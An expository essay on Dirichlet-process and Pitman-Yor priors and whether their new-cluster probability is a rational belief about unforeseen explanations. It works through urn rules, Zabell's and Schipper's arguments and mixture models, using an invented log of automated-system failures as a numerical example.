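# Dirichlet-process and Pitman-Yor priors as a reserve of probability for new explanations

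## How these priors leave room for a new cluster

The Dirichlet process and the Pitman-Yor process are Bayesian prior distributions, used mostly to sort data into clusters without fixing the number of clusters beforehand. Both leave some probability that the next observation belongs to a new cluster, however many observations have already come in. That reserve has interested philosophers as well as statisticians, because Bayesian reasoning otherwise has trouble with possibilities that nobody thought of.

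Under Bayes' rule, a theory that starts with no probability can never gain any. An investigator divides a total belief of 1 among a list of theories, each a complete hypothesis that gives a probability to every possible sequence of observations. When data arrive, the investigator multiplies each theory's share by the probability that the theory gave to those data, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose two theories start at 0.7 and 0.3, and the data had a probability of 1% under the first and 4% under the second. The products are 0.007 and 0.012, which rescale to about 0.37 and 0.63. A third theory that nobody listed starts at 0, so its product is always 0. If that theory is true, more data will only move belief between the two false ones.

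In *Predicting the Unpredictable* (1992), Zabell distinguishes an event that someone has considered and judged to have probability 0 from the harder case of "an outcome for which no slot has been provided". Zabell's example is a traveller in new terrain who expects to see crows and stumbles on a giant panda. The traveller had not listed a panda as a possibility, though it may look quite plausible afterwards.

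The traditional remedy is a catch-all hypothesis that none of the listed theories is true, which takes whatever probability they leave over. It is easy to add but hard to use, because it gives no definite probability to any observation, and Bayes' rule requires one. The Dirichlet process instead includes the chance of something new in its rule for predicting the next observation, without a separate entry for the unforeseen.

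### The urn rule

An urn starts with a single black ball of weight θ (theta), a positive number called the concentration. The chance of drawing any ball is proportional to its weight. After each draw, the ball goes back into the urn with an extra ball of weight 1. The extra ball has a colour never used before if the drawn ball was black, and the same colour as the drawn ball otherwise. After n draws the urn weighs n + θ, so the next draw brings a new colour with probability θ/(n + θ) and an existing colour that has n_k balls in the urn with probability n_k/(n + θ).

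Colours stand for clusters, and this rule is the Dirichlet process stated as a prediction. Thomas Ferguson introduced the process in 1973 as a prior over probability distributions. Blackwell and MacQueen (1973) showed in *Ferguson Distributions Via Polya Urn Schemes* that when an urn of this kind has a continuum of possible colours, the proportions of the colours settle down in the long run, and the settled proportions have the distribution Ferguson defined. Augustus De Morgan had proposed a close relative of the rule in 1838. Textbooks often describe the same rule using a Chinese restaurant with endless tables. Each arriving customer joins an occupied table with probability proportional to the number of people already there, or sits at an empty table with probability proportional to θ (Teh, *Dirichlet Process*).

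The Pitman-Yor process needs one change to the urn. Whenever a new colour enters, its first ball weighs 1 − d instead of 1, and the black ball gains the missing d. The number d is the discount, and it can lie anywhere from 0 up to but not including 1. After n draws that have produced K colours, the chances for the next draw are:

- a known cluster k, with n_k members: (n_k − d)/(n + θ)
- a new cluster: (θ + dK)/(n + θ)

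Setting the discount d to 0 gives the Dirichlet process. Pitman and Yor (1997) worked out the theory of the two-parameter family in *The Two-Parameter Poisson–Dirichlet Distribution Derived from a Stable Subordinator*. The family's definition originated in models of a large population divided into species. The name "Pitman-Yor process" came from later statisticians, including Ishwaran and James in *Gibbs Sampling Methods for Stick-Breaking Priors* (2001), who wanted to introduce the process to data analysts. Teh writes α for the concentration, while Wallach, Dicker and colleagues (2010), in *An Alternative Prior Process for Nonparametric Bayesian Clustering*, use it for the discount.

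In the Dirichlet process, the probability of a new cluster depends only on n and θ, so it falls on the same schedule whatever the data look like. In *Are Gibbs-type priors the most natural generalization of the Dirichlet process?*, De Blasi, Favaro and colleagues (2015) prove that the Dirichlet process is the only prior with this property within the broad class they study. They consider this property too restrictive because the number of distinct values seen so far carries information about how varied the source is. The Pitman-Yor discount raises the probability of a new cluster by an amount that grows with this number, K, so each new cluster makes further ones more probable.

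### Order and exchangeability

Both processes are exchangeable, which means that a set of observations has the same probability whatever order they arrive in, even though early draws from the urn influence later ones. For example, three draws can form a pair and a single in different orders. With θ = 1 and d = 0.5, the probability that the second draw repeats the first and the third is new is 0.5/2 × 1.5/3 = 1/8. The probability that the second is new and the third matches the first is 1.5/2 × 0.5/3, which is also 1/8. The products are equal because the denominators are the same in both orders and the numerators swap places.

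Wallach and colleagues study the uniform process, in which the next observation joins each of the K existing clusters with equal probability, 1/(K + θ), however large the cluster is. This avoids what they call the "rich-get-richer" property, the tendency of Dirichlet and Pitman-Yor clusters to grow in proportion to their size, but the uniform process is not exchangeable. With θ = 1, after the first observation, the order "repeat, then new" has probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, while "new, then match the first" has probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, even though both orders produce one cluster of two observations and one cluster of one.

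By de Finetti's theorem, an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves exactly like a series of independent draws from one fixed but unknown distribution. Under a Dirichlet or Pitman-Yor prior, then, every cluster has its share of the population from the start, and a new cluster is new only to the observer. The probability of a new cluster is the investigator's estimate of how much of the population lies outside the clusters seen so far. In ecology, *A Bayesian theory for estimation of biodiversity* (2025) treats it as the probability of discovering a new taxon, such as a species or genus. One minus that probability is an estimate of the sample coverage, the fraction of the population that belongs to taxa already found.

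### A log with five types

Suppose an operator logs 100 episodes in which an automated system behaved unexpectedly and sorts them into five types. In 60 episodes the system stopped before finishing the job, in 25 it repeated a finished step, in 10 it wrote to the wrong file, in 4 it sent data to the wrong recipient, and in 1 it switched off an alarm. What is the chance that episode 101 belongs to a type not in the log?

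| Next episode | θ = 1, d = 0 | θ = 5, d = 0 | θ = 1, d = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stopped early (60 so far) | 59.4% | 57.1% | 58.9% |
| Repeated a step (25) | 24.8% | 23.8% | 24.3% |
| Wrong file (10) | 9.9% | 9.5% | 9.4% |
| Wrong recipient (4) | 4.0% | 3.8% | 3.5% |
| Alarm off (1) | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| **New type** | **1.0%** | **4.8%** | **3.5%** |

The last row comes from 1/101, 5/105 and (1 + 0.5 × 5)/101 = 3.5/101. The middle column shows the effect of θ alone. *Mixtures of Dirichlet Processes with Applications to Bayesian Nonparametric Problems* (Antoniak, 1974) describes θ as a sort of "prior sample size", which fits the arithmetic, since θ = 5 counts like five imaginary episodes, all of unseen types, added to the 100 real ones. As the log grows, the imaginary episodes matter less.

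A discount of d = 0.5 lowers the probability of every known type by 0.5/101, so rare types lose the largest share of their probability. The probability of the type with 60 episodes barely changes, but the probability of a second alarm episode halves. With θ = 1, a new type is exactly as probable as a second alarm episode when d = 0, and seven times as probable when d = 0.5.

If the same 100 episodes had fallen into 50 types instead of 5, the Dirichlet process with θ = 1 would still give a new type a probability of 1/101, while the Pitman-Yor process with d = 0.5 would give it 26/101, or about 26%. The Pitman-Yor figure seems more reasonable here, because most people who saw 50 types in 100 episodes would expect more new types soon. However, the Pitman-Yor probability depends on the number of types but not on how the episodes divide among them. Five types with 20 episodes each and five types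 with 96, 1, 1, 1 and 1 both give 3.5%, although new types seem much more likely to keep appearing in the second log, where four types have occurred only once. De Blasi and colleagues accept that a rule using all the counts would in principle be best, but they point out that the mathematics becomes hard and that it is unclear how to specify the dependence on the counts so that it reflects an opinion anyone holds.

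Under either prior, exchangeability makes the forecast the same whether the single alarm episode was the third in the log or the ninety-ninth. An operator who had gone 97 episodes without a surprise would probably feel differently from one who had been surprised yesterday.

### How fast new types accumulate

Under the Dirichlet process, the chance of a new type at each draw does not depend on which types have already appeared, so the expected number of types is the sum of these chances. With θ = 1, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/n. It is 5.2 after 100 draws and 9.8 after 10,000, where the number of types has a standard deviation of roughly 3. The expected number grows logarithmically, so it rises more and more slowly but never stops rising.

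With θ = 1 and d = 0.5 the expected number is about 21 after 100 draws and 224 after 10,000. The sum is no longer simple because each new type adds 0.5 to the weight of the black ball. For long sequences Wallach and colleagues give an approximation in which the expected number of types is proportional to n raised to the power d. With d = 0.5, a hundredfold increase in data brings roughly ten times as many types. (The approximation gives 22.6 and 225.7 for the two lengths, a little too high for short logs.)

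The two priors also differ in how much the growth in types varies between runs. *Asymptotic Behavior of Clusters in Hierarchical Species Sampling Models* (Favaro, Feng and Paguyo, 2025) collects the known limit laws. For the Dirichlet process, the number of types divided by log n converges to θ in every run. For the Pitman-Yor process with a positive discount d, the number of types divided by n^d converges to a random value that differs between runs. Two operators using a Pitman-Yor prior with the same θ and d could therefore see new types accumulate in their logs at persistently different rates, and neither log would count as evidence against the prior.

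The two priors also differ in how much of the population they expect to lie outside the first ten types that turn up. Ishwaran and James describe both processes as repeatedly breaking a stick of length 1. The first break gives the population share of the first type to appear, the next break takes a piece of what remains for the next type, and so on. For the Dirichlet process with θ = 1, each break removes half of the remainder on average, so after ten types the expected remainder is 1/1,024, or about 0.1%. For the Pitman-Yor process with θ = 1 and d = 0.5, the average break takes a quarter of the stick at first, then a fifth of what is left, then a sixth, and so on. After ten types the expected remainder is 3/13, or 23%. The Pitman-Yor prior therefore suits sources with a long tail of rare types. Wallach and colleagues call it particularly well suited to natural language processing, where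 it produces the kind of power law that word frequencies follow.

The invented log has five types in 100 episodes, about the number expected with θ = 1 and d = 0. The expected number is about 16 with θ = 5 and d = 0, and it is the 21 given above with θ = 1 and d = 0.5. De Blasi and colleagues give the formula for the probability of a complete sorting of the data, which allows a sharper comparison. The sorting into 60, 25, 10, 4 and 1 is about 1,470 times as probable with θ = 1 and d = 0 as with θ = 5 and d = 0, and about 90 times as probable as with θ = 1 and d = 0.5. Of these three settings, the one with the smallest chance of a new type therefore fits the log best, by a wide margin. The urn rule does not determine θ and d, so someone has to choose them or estimate them from the data. The chance of a new type in episode 101 varies almost fivefold across these three settings, though all of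 them look harmless.

### Mixture models

A person read each episode in the log and assigned it a type, but often the data are only unsorted measurements. A mixture model treats each observation as coming from one of several clusters, each with its own probability distribution, and the statistician has to infer which observation came from which cluster. Nguyen (2015), in *Lectures on Bayesian nonparametrics*, writes the overall density as p₁f(x|φ₁) + p₂f(x|φ₂) + …, where p₁ is the share of cluster 1, φ₁ (phi) is its parameter, for instance its centre, and f is a formula shared by all the clusters.

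Antoniak brought the Dirichlet process into models of this sort. In Ferguson's original use, the distribution drawn from the process generates the observations. That distribution is always discrete, so some observations will repeat exactly, which is awkward for measurements like times or temperatures. In Antoniak's version, the distribution generates a parameter, and the parameter generates the observation. Observations in the same cluster then share a parameter but can differ. De Blasi and colleagues credit Albert Lo with the version that became standard, the Dirichlet process mixture, and call it the most popular model in the field.

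A mixture of this kind has three ingredients. The urn rule, with θ and d, governs how readily new clusters form. The base distribution is the fixed distribution from which each new cluster's parameters are drawn, so it governs where new clusters can lie. The component distribution, Nguyen's f, is the fixed family of distributions that describes how observations vary within one cluster. The three can be changed separately and have different effects, though they are easy to confuse because they are specified together when fitting a model.

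Suppose the log recorded how far the system's running time departed from normal in each episode, in some standard unit. Let the component distribution be a bell curve around the cluster's centre with standard deviation 1, and let the base distribution, from which the centres are drawn, be a bell curve around 0 with standard deviation 3. Take θ = 1 and d = 0, and suppose that all 100 episodes so far form a single cluster centred on 0. Before the next reading comes in, the chance that it belongs to a new cluster is still 1/101.

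After a reading, Bayes' rule multiplies each cluster's weight in the urn by the probability that cluster gave the reading. The existing cluster has weight 100 and gives high probability to readings near 0. A new cluster has weight 1 and spreads its probability widely, because its centre could be anywhere the base distribution allows. This reserve is only 1% of the prior probability, but it is enough for one odd reading to open a cluster. The chance that the episode belongs to a new cluster is about 2% at a reading of 2, 15% at 3 and 80% at 4.

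If the urn rule stays the same but the base distribution widens, so that the standard deviation of the cluster centres is 30 instead of 3, the chance that a reading of 4 belongs to a new cluster drops from 80% to 48%. The probability of a new cluster before the reading is 1/101 in both cases. The wider base distribution spreads the possible centres over a larger range, so a reading of 4 becomes less probable under a new cluster, while its probability under the old one stays the same.

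With the original base distribution, the cluster that opens at 4 is a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and a centre probably near 3.6, because the base distribution pulls it slightly toward 0. An engineer might take the new cluster as a sign of a cause that nobody had considered, perhaps a failing disk, but the model has only gained a second centre. The form of each cluster, f, stays the same. Nguyen's notes describe f as a "known density kernel" and leave the number of components unbounded. The mixture as a whole also assigns a probability to every possible sequence of readings, including those in which new clusters open, so it counts as one theory under the definition that Bayes' rule needs. This leaves open whether a new cluster is a new explanation.

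## The case that the new-cluster probability is a rational belief about the unforeseen

An operator cannot give a probability to "the system forged a signature" before anyone has thought of forged signatures. Anyone who defends 3.5% as a rational degree of belief that episode 101 will be of an unforeseen type therefore has to explain what the belief is about. Zabell worked out a good answer in 1992, and economists have since extended it to betting.

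Zabell calls the difficulty the problem of "unanticipated knowledge". When something happens that nobody had listed as a possibility, people have no old beliefs for their new ones to fit, so it seems they must start from scratch. Yet people learn from such surprises. A traveller who keeps meeting new species of animal concludes that the region has many species and that any particular one is unlikely to turn up again soon.

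### De Morgan's rule

The classical theory could not represent this kind of learning because it needed a complete list of types. Under Laplace's rule, with t possible types, a type that has occurred n_k times in n observations has probability (n_k + 1)/(n + t) of occurring next. Augustus De Morgan wanted to "allow ourselves to imagine there may be sorts not yet come out", and in 1838 proposed adding 1 to the denominator. Each known type then has probability (n_k + 1)/(n + t + 1), which leaves 1/(n + t + 1) for a new one. An operator who lists three types and then sees ten episodes, all of listed types, would give a new type a probability of 1/14.

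De Morgan did not justify the rule or make clear whether any consistent set of beliefs agrees with it. Zabell shows that one does, using an urn that holds one coloured ball for each of the t known types and one black ball, the "mutator". This is the Dirichlet-process urn with θ = 1, except that it starts with coloured balls as well as the black one. Many other urns are also consistent, so a rational person still needs a reason to use this one.

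### Beliefs about recurrence

Zabell's main step is to form beliefs about which sampling times will share a type, instead of about the types themselves. Before the log begins, the operator cannot name the types, but can still ask whether the third episode will be of the same type as the first.

Three episodes can be grouped in five ways: all three match, only the first and second match, only the first and third match, only the second and third match, or none match. Each grouping is a partition of the times 1, 2 and 3, and the operator can give each partition a probability before seeing anything. With θ = 1 and d = 0.5, the Pitman-Yor rule gives 1/8 to each of the first four partitions and 1/2 to the last. Partitions of longer sequences also show how often types recur, so the operator can have an opinion about how common the most common type will be without any idea of what it is.

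A person who knows nothing about the types has no reason to favour one partition over another that has the same number of types seen once, the same number seen twice, and so on. Zabell therefore requires such partitions to have equal probability, and calls a random partition with this property exchangeable. An infinite list of named types cannot have the same symmetry, because infinitely many equal probabilities cannot add up to 1. Moving to partitions therefore makes the symmetry possible, as well as answering the question of what the belief is about.

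### Kingman's theorem

In 1978 J. F. C. Kingman proved a theorem, meant for population genetics, that describes the form of beliefs of this sort. It uses a box of paints in which the first paint fills a share p₁, the second a share p₂, and so on, with the shares adding up to 1 or less. Each observation gets the colour at a random point in the box, and observations with the same colour are of the same type. If the shares add up to less than 1, a point in the leftover part gives a colour that no other observation will ever have.

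By Kingman's theorem, every exchangeable random partition of an infinite sequence behaves as if someone had first picked a paintbox at random and then coloured every observation from it. An operator's exchangeable beliefs about the partition are therefore equivalent to one probability distribution over paintboxes. This distribution describes how large the largest and second-largest shares are likely to be, and how much is left over, without specifying what any of the types are.

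Many distributions over paintboxes are possible, and Zabell recommends one that Kingman found by taking a limit. The derivation starts with t named types and a generalized Laplace's rule, which gives a type seen n_k times a probability of (n_k + a)/(n + ta). With 1,000 named types and a = 0.001, the 995 types that have not occurred in the 100 episodes of the log share a probability of 0.995/101, or 0.985%. As the number of types grows and a shrinks, with ta held at 1, this figure approaches 1/101, the Dirichlet-process value for θ = 1. The probability of any type named in advance goes to 0, but the joint distribution of the largest share, the second largest and so on converges to a limit.

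Zabell calls this limit the "ignorance prior" for partitions and concludes that De Morgan's answer is "far from arbitrary". He seems right about the form of the rule, but the limit does not determine θ. If ta stays at 5 instead of 1, the limit is the Dirichlet process with θ = 5.

### Deriving the rule from postulates

Zabell's 1997 derivation does without the limit, and it yields the two-parameter rule. Bacallado, Battiston and colleagues, in *Sufficientness postulates for Gibbs-type priors and hierarchical generalizations*, set out its assumptions. The sequence is exchangeable, and:

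1. every partition of the observations has some positive probability;
2. the probability of a new type depends only on n, the number of observations, and K, the number of types seen so far;
3. the probability of a known type depends only on n and on how often that type has occurred.

If we re-file one "stopped early" episode in the log under "wrong file", the counts change from 60, 25, 10, 4 and 1 to 59, 25, 11, 4 and 1. There are still 100 episodes and five types, so by postulate 2 the chance of a new type stays the same. By postulate 3 the types with 25, 4 and 1 episodes also keep their probabilities. The third type must therefore gain as much probability in going from 10 to 11 as the first loses in going from 60 to 59. Each extra episode thus adds the same probability to whichever type it joins, so the probability of a known type has the form b(n_k − d), where b is the probability added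 by one episode.

Exchangeability then relates the probabilities for logs of different lengths. "Stopped early, then repeated a step" must be as probable as the reverse order, so d must be the same at every n. "Stopped early, then a new type" must also be as probable as its reverse, which requires 1/b to grow by exactly 1 with each observation. Therefore 1/b = n + θ for some constant θ. The known types together have probability (n − dK)/(n + θ), which leaves (θ + dK)/(n + θ) for a new type.

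Re-filing an episode requires a second type to move it to, so the argument does not cover a log with only one type. For such a log, the postulates allow an extra amount in the probability of seeing the same type again. A fourth postulate removes this extra amount by requiring certainty that a second type will eventually appear. This requirement has odd consequences. With θ = 1 and d = 0, an operator who has seen 100 episodes, all of one type, gives probability 1/2 to that type accounting for all of the next 100 episodes, 1/10 to all of the next 900, and 0 to every future episode. Someone who thinks a system might have only one way to fail should reject the fourth postulate.

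Neighbouring priors come from changing what each forecast may depend on. Gibbs-type priors are the broad class that De Blasi and colleagues study.

| Prior | Probability of a new type depends on | Probability of a known type depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dirichlet process | n | n and the type's count |
| Pitman-Yor process | n and K | n and the type's count |
| Gibbs-type priors | n and K | n, K and the type's count |

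Zabell's 1992 paper contains an argument that rationality does not require the third postulate. Suppose that a die favours one face and the other five are equally likely, but nobody knows which face it favours. Face 1 comes up 20 times in 100 throws. If each of the others came up 16 times, face 1 is probably the favourite, and its probability is about 0.2. If face 2 came up 40 times and the others 10, 15, 10 and 5 times, face 2 is the favourite. Face 1 is then one of five equally likely faces that came up 60 times between them, so its probability is about 0.12. Face 1 has the same count in both cases, so the difference comes from the counts of the other faces. Zabell credits Alan Turing with first noticing, during the Second World War, that such counts carry information.

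The die example was an objection to an older postulate about a fixed list of types, but it applies to the third postulate too, because that postulate has the same form. Zabell also says that any restriction beyond symmetry between the types assumes something about them. The derivation therefore shows what someone should expect if they already think the other counts are irrelevant, but not that everyone should think so.

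### Reading the belief off bets

Schipper (2024), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, answers the possible objection that the 3.5% is only the output of a formula by connecting the number to choices. A person can understand a bet that pays $100 if the next episode is of a type never seen before, even if they cannot name such a type. Schipper asks which preferences over such bets go with the two-parameter rule for people who maximise expected utility.

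Schipper proves that a person's beliefs follow the Pitman-Yor rule if and only if the person's preferences meet four conditions. First, the person is indifferent between bets on any two partitions with the same pattern of counts, such as "episodes 1 and 2 match and 3 differs" and "episodes 2 and 3 match and 1 differs". Second, the person rules out no partition in advance. Third, the value of a bet on a known type depends only on how often that type has occurred and on the number of observations. Fourth, the value of a bet on a new type depends only on the number of types so far and on the number of observations. If the value of a bet on a new type depends on the number of observations alone, the beliefs follow the Dirichlet process.

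Two prices are then enough to find θ and d. Suppose there have been three episodes, the first of one type and the second and third of another. Let z be the fair price, as a fraction of the prize, of a bet that the fourth episode is of a new type, and let k be the fair price of a bet that it matches the first. For someone who values money in proportion to its amount, z = (θ + 2d)/(3 + θ) and k = (1 − d)/(3 + θ). If the prize is $100, a person who would pay $50 for the bet on a new type and $12.50 for the bet on a match has θ = 1 and d = 0.5. One price is not enough, since a person with θ = 5 and d = 0 would also pay $12.50 for the bet on a match, but $62.50 for the bet on a new type. Schipper gives a version of the formulas for people who do not value money in proportion to its amount.

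This is a good argument that the new-cluster probability can be a genuine belief that guides action and that an outsider could measure. It is a weaker argument that the belief is rational, because the conditions on betting restate Zabell's postulates as preferences. The die example is as much a reason to violate the third condition as to reject the third postulate.

### Keeping the old odds

Suppose episode 101 turns out to be of a new type. The operator must now assign some probability to a second episode of that type, and must take it from the probability of other outcomes. The economists Karni and Vierø proposed in 2013 that when people become aware of a new possibility, the odds among the possibilities they already knew should stay the same. Under this principle, which they called reverse Bayesianism, adding a possibility scales down the probabilities of the old ones in proportion. Ordinary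 Bayesian learning instead rules out possibilities and scales up the rest in proportion.

The Pitman-Yor rule satisfies the principle. With θ = 1 and d = 0.5, the weights in the urn before episode 101 are 59.5 for "stopped early", 24.5 for "repeated a step", 9.5, 3.5 and 0.5 for the other known types, and 3.5 for the black ball. After a new type appears, the five known types keep their weights, the new type gets 0.5, and the black ball's weight rises to 4. The probability of "stopped early" falls from 58.9% to 58.3% and that of "repeated a step" from 24.3% to 24.0%, but the odds between them stay at 59.5 to 24.5.

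Reverse Bayesianism alone does not determine how much probability the newcomer should get. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) adds an assumption to narrow this down. The Pitman-Yor rule gives an exact value. In the log, the newcomer gets 0.5/102 and a further new type gets 4/102. Schipper points out that exchangeable partitions do not guarantee reverse Bayesianism in general. The Pitman-Yor rule satisfies it because, under the third postulate, the forecast for a type depends only on n and that type's own count, so the arrival of a new type cannot change the odds between two old ones.

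The philosopher Theo Kuipers proposed a rule in 1973 that breaks the principle. Kuipers treats "new or not new" as a two-way outcome with its own frequency, so the chance of a new type is (K + δ/2)/(n + δ), where δ is a positive constant. With δ = 2, the chance for the log is 6/102, or 5.9%. If one episode in twenty continues to be of a new type, this chance stays near 5%, while the Dirichlet chance would tend to 0 and the Pitman-Yor chance with d = 0.5 would tend to 2.5%, half the actual rate of new types. The known types share the remaining probability in proportion to n_k + λ/K, where λ is a second constant. With λ = 30, the odds of "stopped early" against "repeated a step" are 66 to 31 before a new type appears and 65 to 30 afterwards, so each discovery moves the odds slightly toward the more common type.

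Kuipers's rule is not exchangeable either. With δ = 2, after the first observation, "repeat, then new" has probability 1/6 and "new, then match the first" has probability 1/12. Schipper suggests that Kuipers may not have had repeated sampling under similar conditions in mind.

Sometimes the odds among old possibilities ought to change. Schipper mentions transformative experiences, which alter how a person understands earlier events. Suppose that in episode 101 an intruder issued commands to the system. The operator would suspect that an intruder had also caused some of the wrong files and wrong recipients, and would reasonably think these more likely to recur relative to the harmless early stops. The operator cannot make this adjustment under the Pitman-Yor rule.

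Another case arises when somebody else chooses what to reveal. A supplier who tells the operator about an unlisted fault during a contract dispute probably has a reason for mentioning it, and that reason may bear on the faults already listed. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025), on contracts between a principal and a better-informed agent, addresses this by keeping reverse Bayesianism only for the types of agent that the principal still cannot rule out after the disclosure. The philosopher Mahtani, criticising Richard Bradley's account of growing awareness, argues for a different kind of model, one that includes a person's dispositions toward propositions they have not yet thought of.

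Schipper argues in defence that this does not happen when one is merely sampling objects. That is fair for frogs or words, but a log of failures seems to be an intermediate case, because a new type of failure often tells the operator something about the old ones.

### Harms that happen only once

Kingman's theorem creates a further problem for this position. In an endless sequence, a colour with a positive share of the paintbox turns up infinitely often and a colour from the leftover part turns up exactly once, so no type can recur a few times and then stop. Under a Dirichlet or Pitman-Yor prior the shares always add up to 1, which leaves no leftover part. An operator with either prior who sees an alarm switched off for the first time must therefore be certain that this would happen again infinitely often if the log never ended.

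A type of harm that could occur only once has probability 0 under both priors, and updating by Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of 0. The whole 3.5% is therefore the probability of types that will recur. Richard Price, who published Bayes's essay, wrote in its 1764 appendix that the first appearance of an event gives no reason to think it regular rather than irregular, but these priors assume from the start that it is regular.

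Camerlenghi, Corradin and Ongaro (2021) respond in *Contaminated Gibbs-type priors* by putting back the leftover part, the probability of types that can never recur. Each observation comes from an ordinary Gibbs-type prior with probability β and has one of these one-off types with probability 1 − β. Their version of the Chinese restaurant has a second room where every customer sits alone.

Because order does not matter, the single alarm episode can be treated as the last in the log. With θ = 1, d = 0.5 and β = 0.99, the probability just before it was 1% for a one-off and 0.99 × 3/100, or 2.97%, for an ordinary new type. The chance that the alarm episode was a one-off is therefore 1/3.97, or about 25%. Allowing for both cases, the chance that episode 101 is of a new type is 4.3%, compared with 3.5% under the plain Pitman-Yor prior. The chance of a second alarm episode is 0.37%, compared with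 0.5% under the plain prior. However long the log gets, the chance of a new type never falls below 1%. Unlike the forecast under the plain prior, this one also depends on how many types have occurred exactly once.

Camerlenghi and colleagues tried this on 131,204 records of North American frogs from one family. The records contained 619 species names, 296 of which appeared only once. The researchers fitted the priors to 80% of the records and predicted how many new species the other 20% would contain, repeating this 1,000 times. The typical error was about 9 species with the one-off part and 19 without it. They suspect that many of the names that appeared once were misreported, so these one-offs may not resemble unique disasters.

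The reply works for a source that produces one-offs at a steady rate, but not for an event that could happen only once in all of history, because an endless exchangeable sequence has either no one-off types or infinitely many. A harm that ends the log fits even less well, since under exchangeability it would be as probable in the middle of the log as at the end.

### An unchanging source and a test for "same type"

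The argument assumes that the sampling procedure stays the same from one observation to the next. Schipper defends this assumption by arguing that an agency that funds hundreds of laboratories can treat the circumstances of their discoveries as similar, even though each inventor will insist that theirs were special. Schipper also admits that the world may not be the same after some radical novelties. An operator who updates the system's software every month has less reason than the funding agency to treat observations as similar, because the log mixes episodes from several different systems.

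Under both priors, a person is also certain from the outset that new types will keep appearing forever, as Schipper concedes. That is a strong assumption for an "ignorance prior". Bacallado and colleagues explain that some Gibbs-type priors drop it by allowing a finite but unknown number of types. Schipper's model also requires the person to expect novelty before the first surprise, so it excludes someone who becomes open to the unforeseen only after being surprised.

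Finally, there has to be a settled test of whether two episodes are of the same type, and someone has to apply it to every new episode. Zabell reports that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had considered building a theory of induction on the relation "belongs to the same species as", but put it off as too complicated. Biologists more or less have such a relation for frogs. In the log, whether two episodes count as the same type depends on who sorts them. With θ = 1 and d = 0.5, the chance of a new type is 3.5%. If the operator merges "wrong file" with "wrong recipient", there are four types and the chance falls to 3.0%. If the operator instead splits "stopped early" into 20 separate causes, there are 24 types and the chance rises to 12.9%, although the system has behaved the same way in each case.

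The economist Witt objected in 2009 that Zabell's kind of novelty is minimal, because all the possible outcomes and their meanings are known beforehand. Schipper replies that the outcomes are not known beforehand, which is why the approach works with sampling times. But Schipper agrees that the approach "gives up entirely on the interpretative operation", meaning the work of fitting a new thing into existing concepts. The 3.5% is a degree of belief that episode 101 will match none of the earlier 100 under the operator's own test. A person can hold that belief, and bet on it sensibly, with no idea what would cause the mismatch.

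## The case that a new cluster is only one more of the same kind

One could accept all of Zabell's and Schipper's argument and still deny that the belief it justifies has much to do with new explanations. In a mixture model, every new cluster gets its parameters from the base distribution and its shape from the component distribution, and the statistician fixes both before seeing any data. On this view, the new-cluster probability allows for more clusters but never for a different kind of cluster. Four arguments support the view, concerning the case where only one theory is true, what it takes to open a cluster, the order of events, and models that fit badly.

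### When only one theory is true

Suppose an operator places a Dirichlet process over theories of the system's failures, to leave room for a theory nobody has proposed. The process generates a random distribution G that assigns each theory a probability. A single draw from G determines the true theory, which generates every episode in the log.

If the operator knew G, the probability that theory A is true would be G(A). Since G is unknown, the operator averages G(A) over all the distributions the process might generate. *A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency* (Linero, 2026) gives this average as H(A), the probability of A under the base distribution H, so the operator's prior for the true theory is H. The concentration θ doesn't change this prior, because a belief about a single draw depends only on the mean of G(A). It affects only how far G(A) typically is from H(A),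 through the variance H(A)(1 − H(A))/(θ + 1).

Suppose the base distribution H gives two theories probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, as in the first example of Bayes' rule. The first theory's share in G has a mean of 0.7 whether θ is 1 or 1,000, but its standard deviation is 0.32 in the first case and about 0.014 in the second. The data from that example lead to posterior probabilities of 0.37 and 0.63 in both cases, and a theory that H leaves out stays at 0.

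The urn scheme leads to the same result more quickly. An urn that holds only the black ball always yields a new colour, so the first theory always comes from the base distribution, and here there is no second draw. The n in θ/(n + θ) counts the theories drawn from G, and there is only one of those, however many episodes it produces. The operator therefore does not have 1/101 in reserve for a new theory after 100 episodes. The same holds for the Pitman-Yor process, because its first draw also comes from the base distribution.

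The best reply is that the process is meant for repeated draws. Suppose the system runs at 20 sites, and each site may have its own theory. The operator learns that site 1 follows theory A, which had a probability of only 0.001 under the base distribution. With θ = 1, the probability that site 2 also follows A is (1 + 0.001)/2, or about 50%. If the sites' theories were independent draws from the base distribution, it would still be 0.1%. Once the operator knows the theories at 19 sites, the probability that site 20's theory is a new draw from the base distribution is 1/20.

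This reply seems right. The process does express how far the sites are likely to share theories, but it does not add any theories. As *A Tutorial on Bayesian Nonparametric Models* (2011) explains, the distinct values that turn up in repeated draws are independent draws from the base distribution H. A theory that is new at site 20 is therefore one that H already covered, and a theory with probability 0 under H has no chance of appearing at any site.

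### What it takes to open a cluster

For each new reading, Bayes' rule compares n_k times the reading's density under known cluster k with θ times its average density over the clusters the base distribution could supply.

Suppose 99 running times form a cluster that predicts the next one with a bell curve around 0 with standard deviation 1, and the base distribution for cluster centres is a bell curve around 0 with variance 100. A running time from a new cluster varies because the centre varies and because times vary around the centre, so its density, averaged over possible centres, is a bell curve around 0 with variance 100 + 1 = 101. With θ = 1 and d = 0, the prior chance that the next running time starts a new cluster is 1/100.

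| Reading | 99 × density in the known cluster | 1 × density averaged over the base | Chance of a new cluster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 39.5 | 0.040 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 5.35 | 0.039 | 0.7% |
| 3 | 0.439 | 0.038 | 8% |
| 4 | 0.013 | 0.037 | 73% |
| 5 | 0.00015 | 0.035 | 99.6% |

The base average hardly changes between rows, so nearly all the variation comes from how improbable the reading is under the known cluster. The crossover is at about 3.7. A new cluster therefore mostly means that a value was unlikely by a standard the statistician set beforehand.

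The probability of a new cluster depends heavily on the assumed component distribution. For the same system, raising that distribution's standard deviation from 1 to 2 lowers the probability that a reading of 5 belongs to a new cluster from 99.6% to 3.8%.

New clusters and new causes also do not always coincide. A stopped clock that records a 5 will almost certainly open a cluster, even if the operator has known about the clock for years. An intruder who copies files without affecting the running time produces readings near 0, each of which lowers the chance of a new cluster from 1% to 0.1%.

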